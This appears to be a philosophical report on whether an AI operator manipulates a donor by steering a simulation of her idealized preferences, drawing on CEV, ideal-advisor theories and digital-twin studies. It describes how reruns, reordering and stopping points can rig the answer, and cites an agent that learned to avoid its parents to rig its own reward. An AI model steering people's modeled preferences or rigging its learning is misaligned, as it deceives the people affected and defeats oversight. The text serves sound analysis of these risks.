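# Can an AI manipulate people by modeling their idealized preferences rather than persuading them?

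## What it means to compute what a person would want

A person's idealized preferences are the ones they would have under better conditions, such as fuller information and more time to reflect. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what is good for someone. In this century, some AI researchers have proposed that a machine could work out these preferences from a model of the person and act on them. The machine could do this without needing to discuss the decision with the person or change anyone's mind. If whoever runs the calculation slants it, do they manipulate the person, or wrong them in some other way?

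Suppose that Ruth gives £10,000 to charity each year and lets an AI system choose the charities. She has told it to send the money where she would want it to go after careful reflection. The company that operates the system favours charity A. This case has four versions.

In the persuaded version, the system talks to Ruth. It puts slanted arguments to her until she picks A herself.

In the honest version, the system simulates her deliberation under rules the operator fixed beforehand, and nobody argues with her. The simulation's result determines where the money goes.

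The steered version looks the same to Ruth, but the operator runs the simulation several times, with the arguments in a different order each time. One run ends in A. The operator keeps only that run and sends the money to A, without anyone speaking to Ruth.

In the ratified version, the operator does all of this and then shows Ruth the result, and she agrees with it.

In this report, *Ruth* means the actual person, not a model of her. The *idealization* is the computed answer to what she would want under improved conditions. An *idealization procedure* is the set of rules that turns data about her into that answer: what to learn about her, which arguments to consider, in what order, and when to stop. *Simulated deliberation* is the part of the procedure in which a model of Ruth weighs facts and arguments. The *extrapolator* is whoever or whatever designs and runs the procedure, here the AI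 system and the company behind it. *Steering* means choosing among defensible settings of the procedure because of the answer they give. *Ratification* is Ruth's approval of the answer once it exists. Steering is harder to recognize as wrong than feeding the model false claims about charity A, because any one of the steered runs could have passed as the honest one if it had been the only run.

### Fred and the boxes

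The best-known account of the idea behind such systems is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

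He describes the problem with giving Fred box A in several ways: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen differently, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B had he known the facts. These descriptions all favor the same box for Fred, but they can disagree in Ruth's case. Fred finds out what he got when he opens his box, whereas Ruth's money goes to strangers, and she may never learn whether another charity would have used it better. She may therefore never feel the disappointment or regret that would reveal a mistake, so someone has to work out for her what she would have chosen had she known the facts.

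The friend also has more than one way to get the diamond to Fred. He could tell Fred where it is, let him look inside the boxes, or secretly move the diamond into box A. If he moves it, Fred gets what he wanted and still believes that he guessed right.

The Fred who asks and the Fred who knows differ by only one fact, so the step between them looks trivial. Yudkowsky then turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of study to answer, and different possible future Freds would write different code. To get an answer now, someone has to define a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". It takes in knowledge of Fred's mind and of the world, does something complicated with it, and outputs a reading of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky points out that the label guarantees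 nothing, since someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call that a volition-extrapolating dynamic too.

He offers some measures, which he admits are ad hoc, of how the result can fall short of a clear answer. *Spread* covers cases where the extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute. *Muddle* measures self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance*, which starts at zero with the person's actual decision, measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to their present self and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would agree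 only after extended education and argument, though the answer would then seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, their present self would find the answer incomprehensible.

Even a medium-distance extrapolation can end up far from what a person says they want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Most readers will agree, but the conclusion overrides both Fred's decision and the reason he gave for it.

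Ruth's steered version contains spread, on a natural reading of the term. If changing the order of the arguments changes which charity the model picks, a full report of her volition would list several charities, each with a probability. An operator who keeps only one run reports a single charity and hides the spread.

Yudkowsky does not think people should treat each other this way. He writes that a helpful human should stop extrapolating a friend's volition at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, because human guesses are too unreliable and the urge to interfere with others "for their own good" is too strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky holds that different precautions apply to a superintelligent machine. Ruth's case falls between the two, because a machine runs the simulation but ordinary people,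 at a company that has a favourite charity, choose the settings.

### From one person to everyone

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), concerns humanity as a whole. CEV is what people would want a very powerful AI to do if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article that sets out a later version of the proposal, gives two examples. The AI should prevent a runaway machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone might want that on reflection, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on them.

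Ruth's system does the same thing for a single person, so it avoids the problem of agreement between people. The remaining question is how to improve that person's view. Arbital lists more knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. Adding knowledge is often easy. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, anyone can see that the friend would want the lemonade. Arguments are harder. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations, but somebody has to choose what comes up first, and the operator in the steered version exploits that choice.

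In the 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky suggests that spread, muddle and distance should weaken a positive instruction much faster than they weaken a warning. If remote future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons nobody today can grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, though perhaps a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. When the uncertainty is too high, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely, but never guess. Yudkowsky also forbids programmers to tamper with an extrapolation once it is running. By the end of the paper, he had moved the rules about weakening instructions out of the initial design and treated them as something people might want later. They are still a useful comparison for Ruth's case, because "Send £10,000 to charity A" is a specific positive instruction, the kind for which those rules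 require the most certainty.

### Why informed preferences carry authority

The idea that a better-informed version of a person can speak for that person is much older than AI. Rosati (1995) gave the name "Ideal Advisor" to a family of theories that runs from Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century through John Rawls and Richard Brandt to Peter Railton. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. With full information about himself and his surroundings, and flawless reasoning about means to his ends, he would become Lonnie-Plus, who can see that he needs clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus then considers what he would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position. What he wants for himself would be a poor guide, because he knows everything and has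 no use for more information, which Lonnie may need badly. On this account, something is good for Lonnie if it satisfies the interest that Lonnie-Plus would pick out in this way. Michael Smith gives a related account of reasons for action, in which a person has a reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do. Overton (1996), reviewing that account, explains that the better self has to be an adviser rather than an example because she is calm in situations that make the actual person tense, and the actual person may be unable to do what the calm one would do.

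Both theories have critics, and Smith (2024) withdraws his earlier answer about how reason can criticize the desires that people hold for their own sake in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*. The theories' assumptions about the route to the ideal standpoint matter most to Ruth's case. Railton suggests that a large change in someone's beliefs can be made up of a series of small ones, so we might be able to get from what we know about small changes to the fully informed self. He adds that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, and he calls that a big "if". Smith's theory, as Overton reports it, makes the stronger claim that fully rational people would arrive at the same desires from different starting points, but Overton doubts this. If Smith were right, and a simulation reached full rationality, the operator's reordering would achieve nothing. The steered version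 assumes that real procedures stop well short of full rationality.

A theory of someone's good also differs from a machine that estimates it. In a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author observe that ideal-adviser theories try to define what is valuable for a person, whereas extrapolating one person's volition is a technique for finding it out with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. An estimate can be wrong, and the person producing it can bias it. On Railton's own account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make it true that clear fluids are good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's verdict only reflects those facts. A computed answer therefore has authority over Ruth's money only to the extent that it tracks facts about Ruth, and gains none from being the output of a model of her.

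### From data to action

In a comment on the LessWrong post by crazy88 and the co-author, Yudkowsky outlines the computation. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model will predict that they drink it. So the AI separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the false beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model then predicts that the person would choose water. His 2004 paper describes a more ambitious target, which is to predict how a mind would change if someone inserted new knowledge into it or had it think for a year, and what opinions it would hold after fifty years of growing up.

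For Ruth the process has five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Where the actual Ruth is |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The system gathers her past gifts, her messages and her answers to questions | Present: she gives, writes and answers |
| Procedure | The operator settles which arguments count, their order and the stopping point | Absent, unless someone asks her about the rules |
| Simulated deliberation | A model of Ruth weighs the arguments | Absent: the model stands in for her |
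| Answer | The procedure returns a charity | Absent, except in the ratified version |
| Action | The system sends the £10,000 | Her money moves, and nobody has to speak to her |

The persuaded version needs none of the middle stages, because Ruth deliberates for herself. In the other versions, she may have no further part in the process once the system has its data.

The data stage deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the system still deals with Ruth directly. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers an AI that learns its values by asking people questions and models those people well. Such a system could ask a question when someone is tired, phrase it ambiguously, or choose a hypothetical scenario that brings out a particular answer. An operator could therefore influence Ruth in a familiar way without arguing for charity A. Even an innocent questionnaire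 can have some effect, because asking people about their preferences tends to alter the preferences they express, as Railton notes. To isolate the new problem, we will assume that the data in the steered version are clean and that the slant enters afterwards, when the operator compares the runs.

### Silence as a design aim

Asked what should happen if someone disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky guesses that the system would hurt people by arguing with humanity, or even by displaying its internal reasoning. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies. If they consulted their extrapolated volitions instead, they might one day be told that asking is the only method they have left. He writes that humanity needs a CEV that will "shut up and help". He also says that the system has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to move his opinions towards its output.

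Yudkowsky wants the system to avoid persuasion because this leaves people's own thinking alone, a reason many critics of manipulation would share. He does not want the system's effects to be mysterious, though. In his sketch of a pleasant future under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the system sets a few background rules that people can learn and understand, but it does not give them the arguments behind those rules.

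Yudkowsky's advice about silence has a drawback, and Arbital discusses a version of it. If the builders of a CEV look at its output before letting it act, they can catch a disastrous error, but they may also be tempted to override an answer they dislike. Refusing to look removes that temptation but means they may miss the error. In Ruth's case, only the operator looks. If the system never argues with her, she also never sees the order in which her model received the arguments, or learns that there were other runs. The operator could follow Yudkowsky's advice exactly and still send her £10,000 to charity A every year.

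## How the system that computes an idealization can steer it

In the steered version of Ruth's case, the operator varies only the order of the arguments, but it could change other settings too. Any procedure that turns data about Ruth into the name of a charity requires at least six choices: which data to count, which model to use in her place, which facts and arguments to give the model, what order to give them in, when to stop the reflection, and how to reduce a spread of answers to one. An honest designer could defend more than one option for each choice.

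### Six choices about Ruth

The procedure starts with data about Ruth. Her bank records list her past gifts, her messages contain some of her reasons, and a questionnaire would add what she says she values. These sources can point to different charities. Suppose she gave to charity A for years because a colleague kept asking her to. The records then point to A, and someone has to decide whether those gifts express her values or only her dislike of saying no. Yudkowsky holds that an extrapolation should use only the desires that the person would want it to use, so the system has to settle which desires to use before it works out what the person wants. That decision falls to a computed version of Ruth rather than to Ruth herself, and the procedure already needs some data to compute that version.

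Leaving out someone's worse motives raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who extrapolates people's compassion without their hatred. The programmer has already judged compassion to be the better emotion. Yudkowsky would rather extrapolate the human ability to make such judgments than build in one programmer's judgment.

Next, the operator needs a model to stand in for Ruth. It could give her data to a general-purpose language model, train a model further on the behaviour of many donors, or fit a simple statistical formula to her past gifts. A language model has tendencies before it receives any information about Ruth, and where it has little data about her, its output depends more on those tendencies.

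The operator also has to choose which facts and arguments to give the model, because nobody can include every relevant one. Suppose charity A can document the results of its work, while charity B funds research that will probably fail but could help far more people. Giving the model documented results favours A and giving it long-range estimates favours B, even if both are accurate. The way information is worded can also change the result. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If the answer varies wildly with how the circle is explained, Arbital advises falling back on a simpler method, such as letting them pick their own toppings. The simpler method for Ruth would be to ask her.

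The order of the arguments matters if early ones change how the model weighs later ones. If the model is first given the argument that donors should insist on documented results, it may discount B's estimates later. If the first argument is instead that a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a certain but modest one, the same estimates may tip the result toward B. Six arguments can be ordered in 720 ways, and a simulation will try them all only if it is designed to.

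The operator also has to decide when the simulated reflection stops. The simulated Ruth might favour A after a day, B after a month and A again after a year. It is reasonable to stop after a month, or once her answer has held steady for some number of steps. An operator that watches the simulation can stop it on a day when she favours A, and can usually then find a reasonable rule that would have stopped it that day.

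The last choice is how to act on the spread of answers. Suppose the operator runs the simulation 100 times, and 40 runs end in B, 35 in A and 25 in a third charity, C. If the most frequent answer wins, B gets everything. If the C runs count towards their second choice, and that is A, A wins 60 to 40. The operator could instead divide the money in proportion, which gives A £3,500, or send nothing until it has spoken to Ruth. Each rule is defensible, and anyone who has seen the counts can tell which one favours A.

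### Error, unavoidable influence and steering

A result that favours charity A may come from an *error* in the procedure rather than from someone slanting it. An error is a mistake about something that has a right answer, such as counting a refund as a gift or giving the model a false report that charity B has closed. A programmer can correct such mistakes without knowing which charity the correction will help.

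Even without errors, the system still influences the result, because some argument has to come first and reflection has to stop somewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that his own proposal involves this *unavoidable influence*. Even if well-meaning programmers base the AI on all of humanity, their choice of method makes a difference: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Different reasonable starting definitions might all lead to the same final arrangement, or they might lead to several, each the best by its own standard. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also have a huge effect, and he jokes about rolling dice for the program's random seed. Randomness is also a practical remedy, since an operator can choose at random among equally defensible settings. This would keep the company's fondness for A from affecting where Ruth's money goes, although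 the order of the arguments would still affect it.

Whether an extrapolator is *steering* depends on why it picked a setting. One test is whether the operator would have kept the same order of arguments if the run had ended in B. Another comes from Yudkowsky's response to people who think they should own the world. They may advise him on what a superintelligence ought to do, but he will delete their own names from the advice before he reads it. The operator in Ruth's case could have to justify each setting with the charities' names removed. "Put the best-supported arguments first" would pass this test, but "Put documented results first, because that gets us A" would not.

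A determined operator can pass the second test and still steer. If it knows that documented results are A's strong point, it can choose the order of arguments that favours A, give a neutral reason and run the simulation once. The log would then contain a single run and nothing suspicious. Steering can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the company trains its AI system to increase gifts to partner charities, and the system's tasks include choosing the settings. Training will then favour settings that lead to A, even if nobody at the company ever thinks about the order of arguments. The system will still be using those settings because of the answers they produce.

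An operator can steer the result even with valid corrections. Suppose it examines every run that ends in B, fixes the real mistakes it finds and runs the simulation again, but accepts every run that ends in A unchecked. This removes mistakes that favour B and leaves those that favour A, so the results drift towards A even as the number of errors falls. An auditor who checked only the corrections would find nothing wrong, because each one is right.

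### Steering wheels, off switches and three tries

Yudkowsky bans tampering with a running extrapolation because he thinks it would amount to taking over the world. Until the AI is irrevocably in motion, however, the programmers may refuse to take part, vote to dissolve it, or leave that decision to an outsider he calls the Last Judge. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In Ruth's case, an off switch would leave her £10,000 where it is, while a steering wheel would let the operator choose where it goes.

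Part of his reason is practical. A patch against an outcome the programmers fear complicates the system, which creates new chances for error, and it might rule out something that made more sense than they realized. He thinks anyone who wants to tamper with CEV until it comes out "right" may as well abandon it.

An operator that can stop and restart the computation as often as it likes can steer the result without touching a simulation in progress. If it wants answer A, it can stop any run that doesn't give A, change a setting and start again until one does. Yudkowsky saw this problem in his own proposal. If the programmers reject CEV, they might try another basis, such as an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. He calls it *gerrymandering* if someone searches through adequate solutions for the one that suits them especially well. But he would allow the programmers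 "at least three tries", which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* such options carries log₂(*n*) bits, so three tries give log₂(3), or about 1.58, which Yudkowsky rounds to 1.6. He says programmers should be extremely reluctant to flip through sixteen solutions, which would give 4 bits. Naming one of eight equally likely charities takes 3 bits, so three tries can't guarantee the operator its favourite, but sixteen could carry more than enough influence. These figures are upper limits. For example, if all three tries return B, the operator has had no influence on the charity.

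A system can search among definitions without gerrymandering. If people's extrapolated wishes fail to agree, Yudkowsky would let the system try a small set of plausible definitions to find one that produces agreement. The system must search only for agreement, accept an adequate answer rather than look for the best one, and never force agreement where there is none. His example varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation, and he stresses that it does not try every possible order. If none of the definitions produces agreement, the system should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

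Ruth's operator could adopt a version of this rule. If the first order of arguments doesn't produce a decision, the operator tries a second and accepts whichever charity results. If neither order produces a decision, it reports that. An operator that keeps trying orders until one produces A follows a similar procedure, but its goal is to get A rather than to find out which charity the model would choose.

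### What extra tries are worth

A simple case shows the advantage of choosing afterwards. Suppose each defensible setting leads to A with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that none of *k* settings leads to A is then 0.8^k, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^k. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for a charity that only one setting in twenty leads to.

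| Settings tried | Chance of finding an A when each setting gives it 20% of the time | Chance when each setting gives it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |

Ten tries are not many. An operator with just two defensible options for each of the six choices has 64 procedures available.

The search also makes the answer weaker evidence. Suppose nine out of ten reasonable settings lead to A for one donor, but only two out of ten do for another. If the operator fixes one setting in advance, A is 4.5 times as likely for the first donor as for the second (0.9 divided by 0.2). If the operator searches ten settings for an A, they will almost certainly find one for the first donor, and they will find one for the second 89% of the time. A is then only 1.1 times as likely for the first donor, who would really favour it, so it is almost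 no evidence of which kind of donor Ruth is.

Real settings are not independent, because two procedures that share a model and data will often agree. If they always agree, trying the second adds nothing. The table therefore probably overstates what an operator gains by reordering a few arguments. Changing the model or the data should come closer to an independent try. Searching through settings also can't produce a charity that no defensible setting would choose, so a donor with firm and consistent views is hard to steer.

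An operator that checks each result for errors before sending the money also learns which results to discard. Arbital suggests a way to limit this for CEV. A volunteer looks at the outcome and answers only "proceed" or "stop", in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. This keeps the details of a rejected outcome from guiding the next attempt, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

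Many attempts would be a bad sign even if everyone involved were honest. Arbital warns against a project that takes a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". An honest operator who keeps rejecting odd-looking answers about Ruth will end up with one that looks normal to them. The rejected answers may have been mistakes, or they may have reflected something unusual about Ruth.

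### When a learning process can be rigged

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical treatment of a closely related problem, in which an agent learns what it should aim for while it is already acting. The aim is a reward function *R*, which scores every possible course of events. A learning process *ρ* assigns a probability to each reward function, given the complete history *h* of the agent's actions and observations. If the agent's actions affect which reward function it ends up with, it may be able to push the learning towards one that is easy to score well on.

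The definitions need three more symbols. An environment *μ* is a way the world might be, *ξ* is the agent's initial probability distribution over environments, and *π* is the agent's policy for choosing actions. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule *η* that assigns probabilities to reward functions from facts about the environment alone, such that for every *R* and *h*

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ),

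where the sum runs over all environments. Put less formally, the world settles what the right reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the world. If no such rule exists, the process is influenceable.

The second property is weaker. Let *e(h)* be the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the process gives them after history *h*. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point *g* in the history, the expected result

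Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy *π*, where the sum runs over complete histories. If some policy can shift this expectation, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to score well, with a reward of 10 against 1 for medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns the same thing from either of them, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can decide the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the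 child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents would disagree.

Two orders of arguments can take the place of the two parents. If the operator must pick one order and keep the result, and has no idea how either will turn out, its position resembles the coin-toss case, in which it influences where Ruth's money goes but can't aim that influence. The process becomes riggable if the operator is allowed to run both orders and discard one. It is also riggable if the operator can predict the results well enough, because the definition depends on what the agent believes about the world. An AI system that could foresee the result of each order would be like the child who knows both parents' answers. A rule that limits the operator to a single run therefore protects Ruth less as the system gets better at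 modelling her.

The mathematics doesn't cover all of Ruth's problem. An honest operator can, for instance, choose not to rig a riggable process. An uninfluenceable process can also be wrong, because the definition requires only that some rule connect facts to reward functions. For example, a rule that gave Ruth's money to the first charity in alphabetical order would meet the definition.

In one experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, a simulated agent on a small grid could fetch money, fetch a stethoscope, or visit a parent first. The agent already believed that both parents would say "doctor", but the learning process counted the two careers as equally likely as long as the agent asked neither parent. The agent learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the money. This was worth 4.9 by the agent's own accounting, but −0.1 by the reward function that the parents would have named.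 An extrapolator that stops the simulation just before an argument that would favour B does something similar, without having to feed the model a slanted argument.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a remedy, using the example of an agent told to maximize the reward written in an envelope. If the reward was written an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If it will be written an hour from now, the agent can write in its own reward. The instruction becomes safe again if it refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on. Ruth's honest version resembles the envelope from an hour ago, since the operator fixes the rules before any run, but any mistakes in the rules then stay in place. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process which humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so letting people correct the rules during a run tends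 to let the rules be rigged too.

### What experiments on simulated people add

None of this shows that real models give different answers under different defensible settings, or that they capture much about the individual. Experiments on simulated survey respondents are relevant to both points, but they test a simpler task than idealization because they compare a model's answers with those people gave, not those they would give after reflection.

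*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of *digital twins*, models built from one person's data to predict that person's answers. Each twin was a language model given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

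The twins scored 0.748 on average. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were better at telling people apart. When the researchers correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers for each outcome, the average correlation was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models. They explain the gap between the two measures with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic models might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but their answers are still one point off, just like the demographic models' answers. A twin of Ruth might likewise predict correctly that she cares more about medical research than her neighbour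 does and still send her money to the wrong place.

The errors are also systematic. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model without personal data (a difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of their own human counterparts (0.252). Twins were more likely than their counterparts to agree that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also matched people less well on questions with a socially desirable answer, which is a concern for a system that gives to charity. If Ruth's simulation had similar tendencies, they would push her money towards causes that nobody at the company had chosen. This would be error if a better model was available and unavoidable influence if not. It would become steering if the operator compared several models and kept the one whose tendencies favoured A.

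Other twins have done better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from Park and colleagues, who divided each agent's accuracy by the consistency of the person's own answers two weeks apart. Agents built from interviews reached 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and 0.86 with survey data added. Agents with only demographic information reached 0.74. On economic games, probably the closest of these tests to Ruth's decision about money, the figure was 0.66. Peng and colleagues object that without public data nobody can tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across each person's answers to many questions, which doesn't measure how well the agents reflect differences between people on any one question.

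Better models may not solve this soon. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any combination was 0.23. Wang, Hunt and colleagues found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) that twins can reproduce average human effects while providing little information about which individuals differ from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some measures but did not reliably make the twins a usable substitute for human answers. As Wang and colleagues point out, randomly shuffling simulated answers among the people they represent would not change the average. An operator could therefore show that its simulated donors give as real donors do, on average, and still have no evidence that its simulation of Ruth is accurate.

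The sensitivity to settings is clearest in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025). Cummins used nine language models to simulate the answers of 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins varied the model, the amount of demographic information, how the questions were presented, and either the reasoning effort or the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. This made 252 configurations, most if not all of which Cummins judged defensible.

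The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated people it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the configuration. The most accurate configuration gave 0.24, and raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18. A researcher who wanted to report a negative relationship, no relationship or a strong positive one could have found a configuration that produced it. Randomness in the output doesn't seem to explain this, because the full range also appeared among the configurations with the temperature set to zero.

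With only 85 people, the correlation in the human sample is itself uncertain. To allow for this, Cummins repeatedly split the sample in two and checked whether the simulations predicted the correlation in one half better than the other half did. On average, 45% of the configurations did better than the human half, which is a decent result. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration did better. With many configurations to choose from, someone who can pick one after seeing the results can nearly always present a simulation that outperforms real people.

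Cummins then repeated part of a widely cited study by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model filled in people's missing answers to an American election survey. The original model had reproduced the relationships among the answers well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and real patterns. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 respondents, and the 53 that produced enough usable output had correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The best used an old model, GPT-3.5, at a high temperature. In the first study, the same model and temperature, also with full demographic information, had been among the weaker performers at recovering the relationship between the scales. A configuration's performance on one task was therefore not a good reason to choose it for another.

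These figures describe patterns across groups, and no one in the experiments weighed arguments or reached a decision. Cummins cautions that the figures may not carry over to other kinds of simulation. The results do show that an operator could have room to steer, since settings that all look reasonable can produce very different outcomes. But nobody varied the order of arguments or the stopping point, so the experiments don't show how much either would affect a simulated Ruth. They also don't show that any company steers its simulations.

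Cummins recommends that researchers state in advance what they will use a simulation for and how they will judge it, and publish the results from all plausible configurations. Ruth's operator could do the same, which would reveal the discarded runs. Cummins also advises choosing a configuration on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. In the study of the two scales, the configuration that performed best on one half of the sample gave a correlation of 0.169 there, compared with 0.165 in the human data. On the other half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357. In the larger election sample, the chosen configuration performed much better on the remaining data.

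An operator can run this kind of test on part of its procedure by hiding some of Ruth's past gifts from the model and checking whether the model predicts them. That would help it choose the data and the model for reasons other than their effect on charity A. It can't test the arguments, their order or the stopping point this way, because those settings are meant to take the model beyond what Ruth has thought so far. She has never completed that reflection, so the operator has no answers of hers to compare with the model's.

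## What manipulation is

An operator that reruns a simulation of Ruth until it favours charity A has slanted the answer. Whether the operator has also manipulated Ruth depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. Most of their accounts start from people who flatter, nag, frighten or mislead each other, so it is fairest to test the accounts first on the version of Ruth's case in which the system persuades her by arguing with her directly.

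Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first recorded English use of "manipulation" in its psychological sense to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. He explains manipulation by comparing it with rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Someone who wants Ruth to give to charity A could rationally persuade her by showing her good evidence that it helps more people than other charities do. They could deceive her by saying that charity B has closed when it hasn't. Threatening to publish her medical records unless she gives to A would be coercion, because the threat would leave her only one option she can accept.

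Manipulation seems to include many of the ways to influence someone without giving them reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate, or get her to doubt her own judgment. Most people would call all of these manipulation, although they don't obviously work the same way.

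To help tell the accounts apart, suppose that everything the system tells Ruth is true. It describes charity A's documented results early and at length. It mentions that charity B's research will probably fail, but leaves out the estimates of how many people a success would help. It chooses these arguments because they get donors to pick A. Ruth, the *target* of the influence, knows that the system is recommending A. She doesn't know how it picks its arguments, or that the company has a favourite.

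### Bypassing or subverting reason

According to the most popular account, manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes this view and rejects it. He defines rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's values, adjust both in light of new information, and act on the conclusion.

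An influence bypasses these capacities if they play no part in how it works. In an example that Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her. Few everyday tactics are like that. Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and the Bible, but he quotes Scripture in his speeches so that these voters will think he is one of them. He seems to be manipulating them, yet his plan works only because they can reason. They have to infer from the quotations that he shares their values, and conclude that this is a reason to vote for him.

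Defining manipulation as bypassing also covers too much. Cohen points out that people smile at a clerk to get better service and dress smartly for a job interview. Neither is an argument, but normally nobody would call either one manipulation.

Perhaps manipulation subverts reason instead. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law actively interfere with people's judgment. But Gorin describes a doctor who only exploits a flaw already present in his patient's reasoning. She is ninety, probably has no more than six months to live, and wants an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. To spare her feelings, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Subversion would therefore have to mean preventing someone's rational capacities from working properly, whoever caused the flaw.

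If reason's job is to help people pursue the ends they already have, the definition fails to count James as a manipulator. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Given what he believes, Jacques reasons correctly. A defender of the definition can reply that reason's job is to lead people to do what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. On that view, James does count as a manipulator.

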